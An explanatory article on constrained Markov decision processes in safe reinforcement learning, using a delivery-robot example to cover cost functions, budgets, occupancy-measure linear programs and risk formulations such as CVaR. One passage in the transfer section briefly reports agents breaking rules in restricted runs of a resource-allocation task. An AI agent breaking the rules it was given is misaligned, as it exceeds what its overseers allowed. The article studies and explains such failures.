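# Constrained Markov decision processes and cost constraints in safe reinforcement learning

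## What a constrained Markov decision process is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that measures success at its task. Safe reinforcement learning deals with the harm an agent may do while pursuing that reward. A common approach is to record the harm as a second number, the cost, and cap it with a budget. The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the mathematical model behind this approach. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists concerns that lead researchers to it: robots that work close to people, self-driving cars, and recommender systems that spread false or racially discriminatory information.

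The model predates these concerns. It comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run systems such as queues and networks, where the unwanted outcome was more often a delay or a lost message than an injury.

### States, actions and rewards

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. At each step, the agent observes the current state s and picks an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′|s, a), and the agent collects a reward r(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

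A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a randomised policy may give several actions a positive probability. A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state, not on the time step or on earlier states and actions. Some authors use "stationary" only for deterministic policies, as Feinberg and Shwartz note in the *Introduction* to their *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, but here a stationary policy may be randomised.

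An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single delivery trip. Some tasks have no natural end, and for these the model uses a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The expected return of a policy is the average total it collects, over all the chance in the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own choices:

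J(π) = E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

In an ordinary MDP, the agent tries to maximize J(π). The classical method is dynamic programming, which starts at the last step, finds the best action in each state, and moves backwards one step at a time. This works because the best action in a state does not depend on what the agent does in states it could have visited instead. For the same reason, an ordinary finite MDP always has a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting state.

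### The cost and the budget

A CMDP adds one or more cost functions to the MDP, and a budget for each. A cost c(s, a) is usually zero, and positive when something unwanted happens. Its expected total has the same form as the return:

J_c(π) = E(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …)

A policy is feasible if J_c(π) ≤ d, where d is the budget; with several costs, it must respect every budget. The standard problem, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, and Gu and colleagues state in nearly the same form, is then to find, among the feasible policies, the one with the highest expected reward:

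maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Under this formulation, the agent gains nothing by reducing its cost further below the bound. Gu and colleagues describe the goal as maximising reward and minimising cost, but their formula, like this one, only requires the cost to stay under the bound. A policy that exceeds the bound even slightly is not allowed, however much reward it earns.

The constraint applies to the average cost over many episodes. Other formulations limit the cost of every step or the probability of a costly episode, but the expected-cost constraint is the most common. The problem is also solvable only if some policy satisfies the constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues explicitly assume that one does, but this may not hold in an unfamiliar environment.

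### The two-route example

A delivery robot at a depot must choose between two routes. The short route gives a reward of 10 and has a 20% chance of a collision, which has a cost of 1. The long route gives a reward of 6 and never leads to a collision. The budget is 0.05 expected collisions per trip. Each trip is a single-step episode, so discounting has no effect.

Let p be the probability that the robot takes the short route. Its expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and its expected cost is 0.2p. The reward rises with p, so the robot should take the short route as often as the budget allows. The constraint 0.2p ≤ 0.05 gives p ≤ 0.25, so the best feasible policy takes the short route on 25% of trips. Its expected reward is 6 + 4 × 0.25 = 7, and it has a collision on 5% of trips.

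| Share of trips on the short route | Average reward | Expected collisions per trip | Within the budget of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0 | yes |
| 25% | 7 | 0.05 | yes, exactly |
| 50% | 8 | 0.10 | no |
| 100% | 10 | 0.20 | no |

Over 1,000 trips, this policy sends the robot down the short route about 250 times and has about 50 collisions. Each of those 250 trips is as dangerous as it would be without a budget, but the 750 safe trips bring the average within the budget. If the long route had a 6% chance of collision, no policy would be feasible, because even always taking the long route would have an expected cost of 0.06.

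### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The two-route problem took two lines of algebra because it has one state. With many states, the policy's probabilities interact. If the robot turns left more often at the first junction, it visits the later junctions at different rates, so the reward is a complicated function of all the probabilities. Dynamic programming does not help directly, because the best action at one junction now depends on how much of the budget the policy uses at the others. A method that chooses the action in each state separately cannot account for that.

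The way out is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure x(s, a) of a policy records how often it visits state s and takes action a there. For tasks with a fixed length, *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) defines it as the expected number of such visits at each time step of an episode. In the discounted case, a visit at step t counts γᵗ, and a factor of 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to one:

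x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected return is then a plain weighted sum, J(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ), and the expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r. Both are linear in x. The whole problem becomes a linear program, the task of maximising a linear function under linear limits, for which fast and reliable solvers have long existed:

- Maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a).
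- Keep Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d, which is the budget.
- For every state s, keep Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) x(s′, a′), where ρ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s. This is flow conservation: the time spent in a state has to match the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from elsewhere.
- Keep every x(s, a) at zero or more.

The factor 1 − γ on the budget is easy to forget. Kushwaha and colleagues omit it from their version of the program, although their definition of x includes it. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 10 becomes 0.1 in the program, so entering 10 makes the budget a hundred times too large.

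Once a solver has found the best x, the policy π(a|s) is x(s, a) divided by the total of x over all actions in s. In states that the policy never visits, it can choose any action. The same division shows that an agent can't do better by remembering its past. Applied to the occupancy measure of any policy, including one that uses memory, it gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and cost. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) goes through the proof.

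For the delivery robot, the program has two unknowns, x(short) and x(long), which add up to 1. The solver maximises 10x(short) + 6x(long) while keeping 0.2x(short) at or below 0.05, and it returns x(short) = 0.25 and x(long) = 0.75.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Neither of the robot's two deterministic policies is optimal. Always taking the short route exceeds the budget, and always taking the long route earns one point less reward per trip. Kushwaha and colleagues connect randomised optima with problems that have several constraints, but this example has a randomised optimum with only one.

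The reason is geometric. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a flat-sided solid that may have many dimensions, and its corners are exactly the deterministic policies (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008, *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*). A linear function reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner, so without a budget some deterministic policy is optimal. A budget cuts through the polytope and creates new corners. For the robot, the polytope is a line segment with "always long" at one end and "always short" at the other. The budget cuts the segment a quarter of the way along, and the optimum is at the cut.

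The same geometry limits how much a policy needs to randomise. Denardo and colleagues show that, with K constraints, some optimal policy is a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies, which can be arranged in a sequence so that each differs from the next in a single state. With one budget, a robot navigating ten thousand junctions therefore needs to randomise at no more than one of them. Only constraints that bind count towards K, according to *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026). If the delivery robot's budget were 0.3 instead of 0.05, the constraint would not bind and the best policy would be to take the short route every time.

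The optimal policy in a constrained MDP also depends on where episodes start, which need not be true in an ordinary MDP. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right. On the left the agent may stay or move right, and on the right it can only stay. The main reward is 1 for moving right and 1 for being on the right. A second reward, which must average at least zero, is +1 for being on the right and −1 for moving there. Only the first step counts. The average is taken over all episodes, so those that start on the right can offset moves from the left. If every episode starts on the left, the agent can never move. If at most half do, it can move every time. If three quarters do, the best policy on the left is to move with probability one third.

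The post partly agrees with critics of randomising. It gives the example of a website that randomly decides what each customer sees. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers would make such a system reproducible, the post grants, but accountability and explanation would remain problems. The problem is more serious for the robot, because a pedestrian hit on the short route would learn that the robot was there because of a random draw. A fixed rota, with the short route on every fourth trip, would produce the same averages without a draw, but it would hardly give the pedestrian a better explanation.

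Restricting the robot to deterministic policies loses one point of reward per trip, and the post notes that in general the loss can be as large as the gap between the best policy and the worst. Even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The proof starts from an old puzzle, whether a round trip exists that visits each town on a map exactly once, and turns it into a question about policies. Towns become states, roads become actions, and each departure from the home town earns a reward of 1. A deterministic policy that returns home every N steps earns exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ), and if N is the number of towns, only a full tour earns that amount. Two constraints, one from above and one from below, force the return to equal it, so finding a feasible deterministic policy means finding the tour. If randomised policies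 are allowed, the linear program can find a feasible policy instead.

### From operations research to deep learning

MDPs date from the 1950s. Feinberg and Shwartz write that for roughly the first thirty years, most research centred on optimality equations and solving them by dynamic programming. Problems with several criteria did not fit that method, and they became a significant part of the field's work in later decades.

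Kushwaha and colleagues credit Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* with introducing the model, but the problem appeared in print earlier. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989), in *Operations Research*, dealt with maximising a long-run average reward under K average-cost constraints. Feinberg and Shwartz's *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) found optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits the random draws along any one run, whereas a stationary policy may have to keep drawing every time it returns to the same state. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998) developed the Lagrangian theory, which replaces the budget with a penalty proportional to the cost.

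The book gathers the theory into one treatment, from finite problems to infinite ones. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and loss probabilities low and throughput high. One chapter works through flow and service control in a single-server queue.

The linear program needs a complete table of transition probabilities and one unknown for every pair of state and action. This is feasible for a queue but not for a robot with a camera, which has too many possible states. Even for a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible images has about 17,000 digits. Theorists still use the linear program for small problems in which the agent must learn the transitions from samples, as in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* and *Achieving Instance-dependent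 Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024). For large problems, researchers turned to deep reinforcement learning, which stores the policy in a neural network and improves it by trial and error.

Kushwaha and colleagues trace learning with limits on the probability of failure back to Geibel and Wysotzki in 2005. In 2017 Joshua Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization, a method for training neural-network policies under an expected-cost budget of the kind defined above. Five years later Gu and colleagues still called deep safe reinforcement learning for large, continuous problems "a relatively new area". Neural-network methods address the same problem but are not guaranteed to solve it. A linear program returns the best policy, but *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* says that gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, can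 be expected to find only a locally optimal one, which is better than similar policies but may not be the best overall.

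## Writing the cost function

The delivery robot's cost function is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It assigns the same cost to a scraped bumper and a broken leg, ignores near misses, and works only if some device can detect collisions. The training algorithm receives only the resulting number, so the designer has to decide how to handle severity, near misses and detection before training.

### Turning an outcome into a number

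The simplest cost is an event indicator, which is 1 when the forbidden event happens and 0 otherwise. *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among things it should avoid. By default, its costs are indicators at each time step, so a robot that stays in a danger zone for ten steps accumulates ten times the cost of one that crosses it in a single step.

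An indicator cost works badly when the harms differ in severity. Suppose the delivery robot gains a third route, through a loading yard, with the same reward of 10 as the short route and a 15% chance of a collision, always with a forklift. Under the indicator, the yard looks safer than the short route (0.15 against 0.2), so the best policy goes through the yard on a third of trips, for an average reward of about 7.33, and hits a forklift on 5% of trips. If a bump has a cost of 1 and a forklift collision a cost of 10, the yard's expected cost rises to 1.5 per trip and the robot goes back to the short route. The designer then has to justify counting one forklift collision as ten bumps, and a budget of 0.05 no longer means five collisions per hundred trips. Graded scores are also hard to collect from people. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024)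 uses a yes-or-no cost partly because earlier research had found that people give less consistent answers on a numeric scale.

The designer must also choose whether to assign a cost to the harm itself or to getting close to it. Safety Gym has both kinds of cost. Its "vases" are small blocks that represent fragile objects, and the robot incurs a cost for touching or moving them. Its "hazards" are circles on the floor with no physical presence, and the robot incurs a cost for being inside one. A cost for nearness gives the learner more frequent signals and an earlier warning, but it also forbids a lot of harmless behaviour. If 60% of the delivery robot's short-route trips bring it within half a metre of a pedestrian, and the designer budgets 0.05 such approaches per trip, the robot can use the short route on only 8% of trips instead of 25%. The harm itself is often easier to define. Srinivasan,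 Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to be Safe* that anyone can see that a robot has fallen over or dropped an object, while the conditions that lead there are difficult to write down.

When a task involves several kinds of harm, combining them into one cost is simpler but lets a policy trade one kind for another. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object, plus an aggregate that is either their sum or an indicator of whether any of them is above zero. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues used the aggregate indicator with a single budget. A policy can then use the entire budget on the kind of violation that earns the most reward, and a step in which the robot hits two things counts as one violation. Separate budgets for each kind of harm prevent this, but the designer must choose a limit for each.

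### Who or what records the cost

A contact sensor is quick and needs little computation, but it detects only what touches it. A formula, such as "1 if the speed exceeds 2 metres per second", works only if every variable in it can be measured. In Chirra and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the reward can be as simple as the travel time. But a cost for aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking must account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, which takes a lot of computation in a realistic simulator.

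Instead, a person can label the behaviour, and a network called a cost model can learn to predict the cost from the labels. In the method of Chirra and colleagues, an evaluator watches a whole episode, the program cuts it into segments, and the evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The program gives every state the label of its segment and trains a classifier on these labels. A dangerous state always gets the label "unsafe", but a safe state gets mixed labels, and if it appears in unsafe segments more often than in safe ones, the classifier wrongly gives it a cost of 1. For the delivery robot, that could be the harmless stretch of pavement just before a blind corner. The classifier errs only in this direction, so if the feedback covers every state, a policy that meets the budget on the learned cost also meets it on the true one, but the policy is overly cautious.

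To save the evaluator time, the program queries only episodes containing states it has not seen before, which came to about 1,950 queries on average in one comparison. In seven of eleven benchmark tasks, the trained agents reached about 80% of the performance of the best run of a method with access to the true cost. The evaluator, however, was a script that read the true cost function. Real people make mistakes, which the researchers list as a limitation. In the driving tasks, they also had to label each step separately, because the untrained car drove so badly that every longer segment would have been unsafe.

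Cost models can also learn from comparisons, in which a person says which of two outputs is more harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises this method for language models because the model has to give one answer a higher cost even when both are harmless. This does no damage as long as both scores stay within the harmless range, but the paper shows cases in which a comparison-trained model scored a safe answer as harmful. The paper instead trains a classifier on labelled examples. A designer without labels may still be able to infer the cost from the behaviour of careful people.

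### Costs that depend on the past

In a CMDP, the cost c(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, but many real rules do not fit this form. Suppose a parcel survives one knock but breaks at the second. If the state includes only the robot's position and speed, no function c(s, a) can give the right cost, because it cannot account for whether the parcel has already been knocked.

The remedy is to include the relevant history in the state, here as a flag that records whether the parcel has been knocked. A map with 10,000 junctions then has 20,000 states. If the robot carries 20 parcels, each with its own flag, each junction has 2²⁰ states, about a million. The earlier result that an agent gains nothing from memory applies to this larger state. A robot that cannot observe the flag cannot know that it should slow down after a knock.

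Human labels can also depend on earlier events in ways that are easy to miss. An evaluator who watches a whole episode may object to the second knock because of the first, but a classifier that receives one state at a time has no information about the first knock.

### Rare events

Suppose one short-route trip in 10,000 seriously injures someone. After 1,000 such trips, there is about a 90% chance that the robot has recorded no injury. Its estimate of the cost is then zero, so the policy appears to satisfy any budget. Because the worst harms are usually the rarest, an indicator for the harm itself gives the learner the least information about them.

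One way to learn more from each failure is to use it to evaluate the steps that led to it. Srinivasan and colleagues train a "safety critic", a network that estimates the discounted probability that a state and action will lead to failure. A failure state has the value 1, and any other state has γ times the expected value of the next one. With γ = 0.9, a state ten steps before a certain fall has a value of about 0.35, so the robot can learn about all ten steps from a single fall. The robot still has to fall sometimes, and the researchers let it do so in an easier practice task where failures are tolerable.

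The problem is worse for an agent that learns only from recordings. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose operators stop it whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The data contain no collisions, and the last state before each intervention counts as safe, although the robot was moving too fast to stop by itself. When the researchers removed all the unsafe data from 17 simulated tasks, FISOR, a leading method for learning from recordings, did not produce a safe policy in any of them.

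### A cost for "do not damage objects"

For the delivery robot, a designer might write this rule as follows, with a list of the fragile objects along its routes:

c(s, a) = 1 if, during the step, the robot touches a listed object or a listed object moves by more than 1 cm; otherwise 0.

This is close to Safety Gym's rule for vases, and a simulator can compute it exactly. It still leaves out two kinds of damage:

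- **The parcel.** The robot has to touch and move the parcel to deliver it, so the designer must leave it off the list. If the robot then drops or crushes the parcel, the cost is 0.
- **The splash.** The robot drives quickly through a puddle and soaks a cardboard box on the kerb. It has not touched the box, and the box has not moved, so the cost is again 0.

The rule also assigns a cost when the robot brushes harmlessly against a flowerpot. A cost for the damage itself, such as 1 whenever a step leaves an object in worse condition, would cover all three cases, but contact sensors cannot measure an object's condition. A broader rule, which needs no list, forbids anything the robot cannot undo. Ray and colleagues reject it as a general definition of safety because it also rules out good irreversible actions, such as handing over a parcel. A correct list can also leave things out on purpose.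 Safety Gym's easier goal tasks, for example, include one vase but assign no cost for hitting it.

### The case for a separate cost

The designer could also skip the cost and subtract a penalty from the reward. Ray and colleagues argued in 2019 that safety requirements should stay apart from the task and that constraints are the natural way to express them. They appeal to the practice of safety engineering, which keeps a system away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. They make two objections to the penalty:

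- There is no reliable way to work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.
- A fixed penalty that gives a safe policy at the end does nothing to ensure that the agent stays within its safety limits while it is still learning.

The two-route example supports the first objection. If each collision costs w points of reward, the short route is worth 10 − 0.2w on average and the long route 6. With w below 20, the robot always takes the short route and has a collision on 20% of trips. With w above 20, it never takes the short route. At exactly 20, the routes are worth the same, so the reward gives the robot no reason to take the short route on 25% of trips, the share that a budget of 0.05 allows. A separate cost does not resolve the second objection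 by itself, because the training algorithm must also respect the budget from the start. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP framework does not provide a method for doing so.

They also say that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that a budget expresses this point. This is plausible for a speed limit. But a 4% rate of collisions with pedestrians is clearly better than 5%, and a budget that allows 5% gives the agent no reason to prefer the lower rate.

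### The critique and the reply

Ray and colleagues report a common criticism of their approach. The central worry about advanced AI systems is that people will specify the wrong objective, and constrained reinforcement learning still needs a person to write the reward, and usually the costs as well. An error in either can make an agent unsafe, so on this view constraints only move the problem. Many safety researchers therefore prefer to learn what people want from data, such as comparisons between behaviours, rather than write safety rules by hand.

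Ray and colleagues reply that the two approaches are compatible, since any technique that learns a reward from human data can also learn a cost. The work of Chirra and colleagues supports this, at least with a simulated evaluator. But a learned cost can be wrong too, so compatibility does not answer the objection. Ray and colleagues also point out that suitable cost functions can express a very wide range of constraints. This helps little in the splash example, where a cost for soaked boxes could be written, but the designer did not think of it and would not have thought of a penalty for it either.

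A separate cost lets the designer state the limit in units of harm, such as five collisions per hundred trips, and then count collisions to see whether the agent keeps to it. A penalty of 19 points does not allow this check. The specification can still be wrong, as the critics rightly say.

Ray and colleagues conjecture that separating "dos" from "don'ts" makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and makes agents satisfy them more robustly. They argue that a reward for assembling one product gives little information about how to assemble another, while a cost for striking a human matters whatever the agent is building. They did not test this reasoning with an experiment.

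### Do "don'ts" transfer better than "dos"?

Later work gives some support to the claim that costs transfer. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function with a simple simulated robot, which can only turn and move forwards or backwards on a flat plane, and used it unchanged to train a four-legged robot from scratch. They left out the sensor readings that describe the robot's own body, so the cost depended only on the surroundings. In a task with obstacles and a cost limit of 40, the four-legged robot had an average cost of 37.3 and a return of 1.20 with the learned cost function, compared with 40.9 and 1.45 with the true one. In a second task, the learned cost function again gave fewer violations and a somewhat lower return. Each result is an average of only three runs. In each experiment, both robots had the same task, so the results show transfer only between bodies. *Maximum Causal Entropy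 Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a reason to expect such transfer, noting that constraints often belong to the environment, as traffic rules apply to every vehicle on the road.

Experiments on transfer between tasks come closer to testing the conjecture. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains a network to predict how many steps separate a state from an unsafe one. The network learned this on a button-pressing task in Safety Gym and then stayed frozen while the robot learned to reach goals. Compared with a robot that reused only its old policy, the robot with this network learned faster while keeping to several different cost limits. Both tasks contain the same circular hazards, so the robot had to avoid the same things in each.

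Srinivasan and colleagues trained a safety critic on a practice task, then used it on harder versions of that task. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second fell in about 5% of cases while learning to run at 0.4, and a robot without the critic fell about three times as often. When a robotic hand had to turn a cube further than in practice, the critic reduced the number of drops but made the hand so cautious that it performed worse than an unconstrained one. Their safety guarantee assumes that practice covers the states the robot meets later, which is the assumption most likely to fail in a task very different from practice.

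Safe behaviour transfers less well than the cost does. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, almost every method exceeded the cost limit in one navigation task when it started from a policy trained without constraints, though the same procedure helped in a walking task. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that agents with safety training on a reporting task broke the rules in 17 of 62 restricted runs (27.4%) on a resource-allocation task, compared with 28 of 62 (45.2%) for agents trained only on the task. Agents with the same safety training broke no rules in 48 attempts on the reporting task.

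Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that part of the difficulty of carrying safe behavior over to new tasks is inherent. They trained agents to imitate either a teacher who worked safely or one who ignored safety, and measured how far the agents strayed from the teacher on new tasks. A simulated quadcopter copied both kinds of teacher well on familiar destinations. On new ones, its error was 24.8 with the unsafe teacher, 144.7 with a teacher who avoided forbidden zones, and 194.2 with a teacher who prepared for disturbances such as a sudden push. A small language model that learned to fill in customer records showed the same pattern, with an error of 16.9 for the unsafe teacher and 25.9 for the safe one. Their explanation is that a small change in the task can require a large change in the safe way to do it, which they prove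 for a simple class of control problems under certain conditions.

This result does not contradict the conjecture, although it appears to. The forbidden zones in the quadcopter experiment were the same for every destination, but the agent failed to apply them to a new flight path because it had learned to copy actions and never received the cost. Ray and colleagues may well be right that a cost function for one task is useful in the next, but the agent probably has to train against it again each time. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, do a version of this by reusing old policies but recomputing the weight on the safety constraint for each new task. Their agents visited unsafe states less often than those of competing methods. The claim that costs transfer better than rewards remains harder to judge. Chirra and colleagues, for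 instance, assumed that the reward was known and transferred only the cost.

### Cost functions written by language models

A language model may be able to write the cost function if the hard part is turning a sentence into a formula. *E2CFD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes its system as the first to use one this way in safe reinforcement learning. The language model received a description of the task, the safety requirement and the original reward and cost code, and wrote several candidate cost functions. The researchers added some imperfect handwritten ones. A program removed candidates with syntax errors, and a person removed those that clearly contradicted the requirement. The system then trained a robot briefly with each remaining candidate and scored the results with a function that the language model had also written. It combined the candidates in proportion to their scores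 and gave the combination back to the language model for another round.

The test used one Safety Gym navigation task with hazards in fixed positions, and three runs per method. A robot that ignored safety entered hazards 0.22 times per episode. With the generated cost functions, this fell to between 0 and 0.039, depending on the settings, and training took 8% to 79% longer. In one setting, the robot completed its task in only 87% of episodes.

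E2CFD adds the generated function directly to the reward, so it gives up the separation between reward and cost that Ray and colleagues recommend. Its good result is consistent with their objection that nobody can check a penalty before training, because E2CFD finds its penalty by training robots and observing their behavior. A fixed layout also makes the task easier, since a cost function can be fitted to its hazards.

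The more recent system of Xue and colleagues keeps the cost separate and addresses the problem of recordings without accidents. The researchers give the language model a description of the safety rule and ask it to write a stricter version that also marks states close to a violation as unsafe. The resulting function must flag all of 100 unsafe examples and only a limited share of the safe data. If it fails, the language model gets the results and tries again. A learned simulator of the robot then generates imaginary accidents for training. The simulator becomes less accurate with every step, and the stricter rule helps because the simulator has to predict fewer steps ahead to reach a state marked as unsafe.

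The table shows the results of adding this procedure to three existing methods. Rewards are scaled relative to the lowest and highest in the original data.

| Method | Safe tasks out of 17, without | Safe tasks out of 17, with | Average reward, without | Average reward, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Safety improved a lot and reward fell a lot, although some of the lost reward came from unsafe behaviour. "Safe" here means a cost of at most 10 per episode, while the stated aim was zero. Safety became markedly worse when the researchers dropped the instruction to be strict, the check against data or the simulator, so the language model's first draft does not fully explain the improvement. DeepSeek R1 gave less safe results than o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design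 in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) reports a similar result for reward functions, where the average function that a language model wrote failed and only repeated attempts produced good ones.

Both systems start from a safety rule that a person has already put into words. The 100 unsafe examples can reveal that a cost function misses a known kind of accident. But if all of them show the robot bumping into flowerpots, a cost function that assigns no cost to the soaked box still passes the check.

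## Setting the budget and choosing the kind of constraint

A cost function assigns a number to each of the delivery robot's trips. The designer must then decide which property of that number to limit and how low to set the limit. The budget of 0.05 applies to average collisions per trip, but it could instead apply to the probability of a collision, the average over the worst trips, the risk at each junction, or every trip. Depending on that choice, a budget of 0.05 allows anywhere from zero to 100,000 collisions in a million trips.

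Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common formulations. In the formulas below, C is the total cost of one episode, c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, and P is probability.

### Expected cost

E(C) ≤ d

The standard CMDP limits the expected cumulative cost. Wachi and colleagues attribute this constraint's popularity to its having the same form as the expected return, so that a weighted sum of reward and cost is also an ordinary return. The constraint allows any pattern of harm whose average is low enough. For the robot, taking the short route on 25% of trips means about 50,000 collisions per million trips.

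The harm can also fall unevenly across starting positions. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained policies to balance a simulated double pendulum, a pole with two links, under an expected-cost constraint. Only the starting position was random. Two standard methods kept the average cost within the limit, but their policies prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others. A few test episodes resembled those of an unconstrained agent. Similarly, a robot that serves several depots could keep its average cost within the limit while concentrating its collisions at one of them.

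Discounting also weakens the constraint late in an episode. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a collision at step 0, so a long episode can end in collisions and still meet the budget. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, drop the discount from one of their safety constraints because future threats often matter as much as the current one.

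### The probability of a bad episode

P(C ≥ a) ≤ β

A chance constraint limits how often the cost reaches a level a. If at most 5% of trips may include a collision, the robot again takes the short route on 25% of trips, because a trip in this example has at most one collision. Chance and expected-cost constraints can give different results when a trip can have several collisions. A robot that hits one pedestrian on 5% of trips and a robot that hits ten on 5% of trips both satisfy the chance constraint, but their expected costs are 0.05 and 0.5.

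The expected number of collisions is at least the probability of one or more collisions, so an expected-cost budget of 0.05 also keeps that probability at or below 0.05. Wachi and colleagues note that chance constraints are hard to handle directly, so researchers sometimes rely on this bound and solve the expected-cost problem instead.

The version used in finance is the value at risk, VaR_α(C), the smallest number z for which P(C ≤ z) ≥ α. With α = 0.9, a limit of 0.05 on the value at risk only requires 90% of trips to be free of collisions. The robot can then take the short route on half its trips, which leads to 100,000 collisions per million trips, twice as many as under the expected-cost constraint. Chow and colleagues point out that the value at risk also doesn't measure how large the costs beyond it are.

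### The mean of the worst outcomes

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) } ≤ d

The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst share 1 − α of episodes. The best value of the cut-off ν is the value at risk. For the worst 10% of trips, α is 0.9. If the robot takes the short route with probability p ≤ 0.5, the best cut-off is 0 and the formula gives a CVaR of 0.2p / 0.1 = 2p. A limit of 0.05 therefore lets the robot take the short route on at most 2.5% of trips. At that rate, it earns 6.1 on average and has about 5,000 collisions in a million trips.

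Two details of the definition can make this calculation wrong. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a common verbal description, the expected cost given that the cost is at least the value at risk. For this robot the value at risk is 0 and every trip costs at least 0, so the description gives the average over all trips and a limit ten times looser. Chow and colleagues give the same description for continuous costs, where it is correct. The second detail is the meaning of α, which some authors use for the size of the tail. Entering 0.1 in the formula above instead of 0.9 averages over the worst 90% of trips, and the robot then takes the short route on 22.5% of all trips.

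The CVaR constraint still limits only the average cost of the worst 10% of trips, so it would allow one trip in 2,000 to have ten collisions if the others had none. When a collision always costs 1 and few trips have one, the constraint is the same as an expected-cost constraint with a budget of 0.005. It differs from such a constraint with a smaller budget only when costs vary more widely, as they do for investment portfolios, where finance first applied the measure.

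### A limit at every state

The simplest version limits the expected cost of each step, E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξₜ, where the limit ξₜ may change over time. A stricter version requires c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξₜ with probability one, which suits a speed limit that changes along a road. Both cover only the current step, and a robot moving too fast may be unable to avoid a collision several steps later. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, therefore limit the expected future cost at every state that the agent visits:

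Q_c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ δ

Here Q_c(s, a) is the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. At the depot, the short route has a Q_c of 0.2, which exceeds the limit of 0.05. Safe trips on other days cannot offset the excess, so the robot always takes the long route. If the limit δ were 0.2, the robot could take the short route every time.

Zhang and colleagues set δ to 0.1 for six tasks. With γ = 0.99, even a 100% chance of a collision 100 steps ahead exceeds this limit, so the agent has to steer away long before the collision would happen. But if nothing else goes wrong afterwards, an action with a 9% chance of an immediate collision has a Q_c of 0.09 and is allowed.

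Small risks can also add up. Suppose a route has 20 road crossings, each with a 1% chance of a collision. The robot meets a per-step limit of 0.01 at every crossing but still has 0.2 expected collisions per trip, as many as on the short route.

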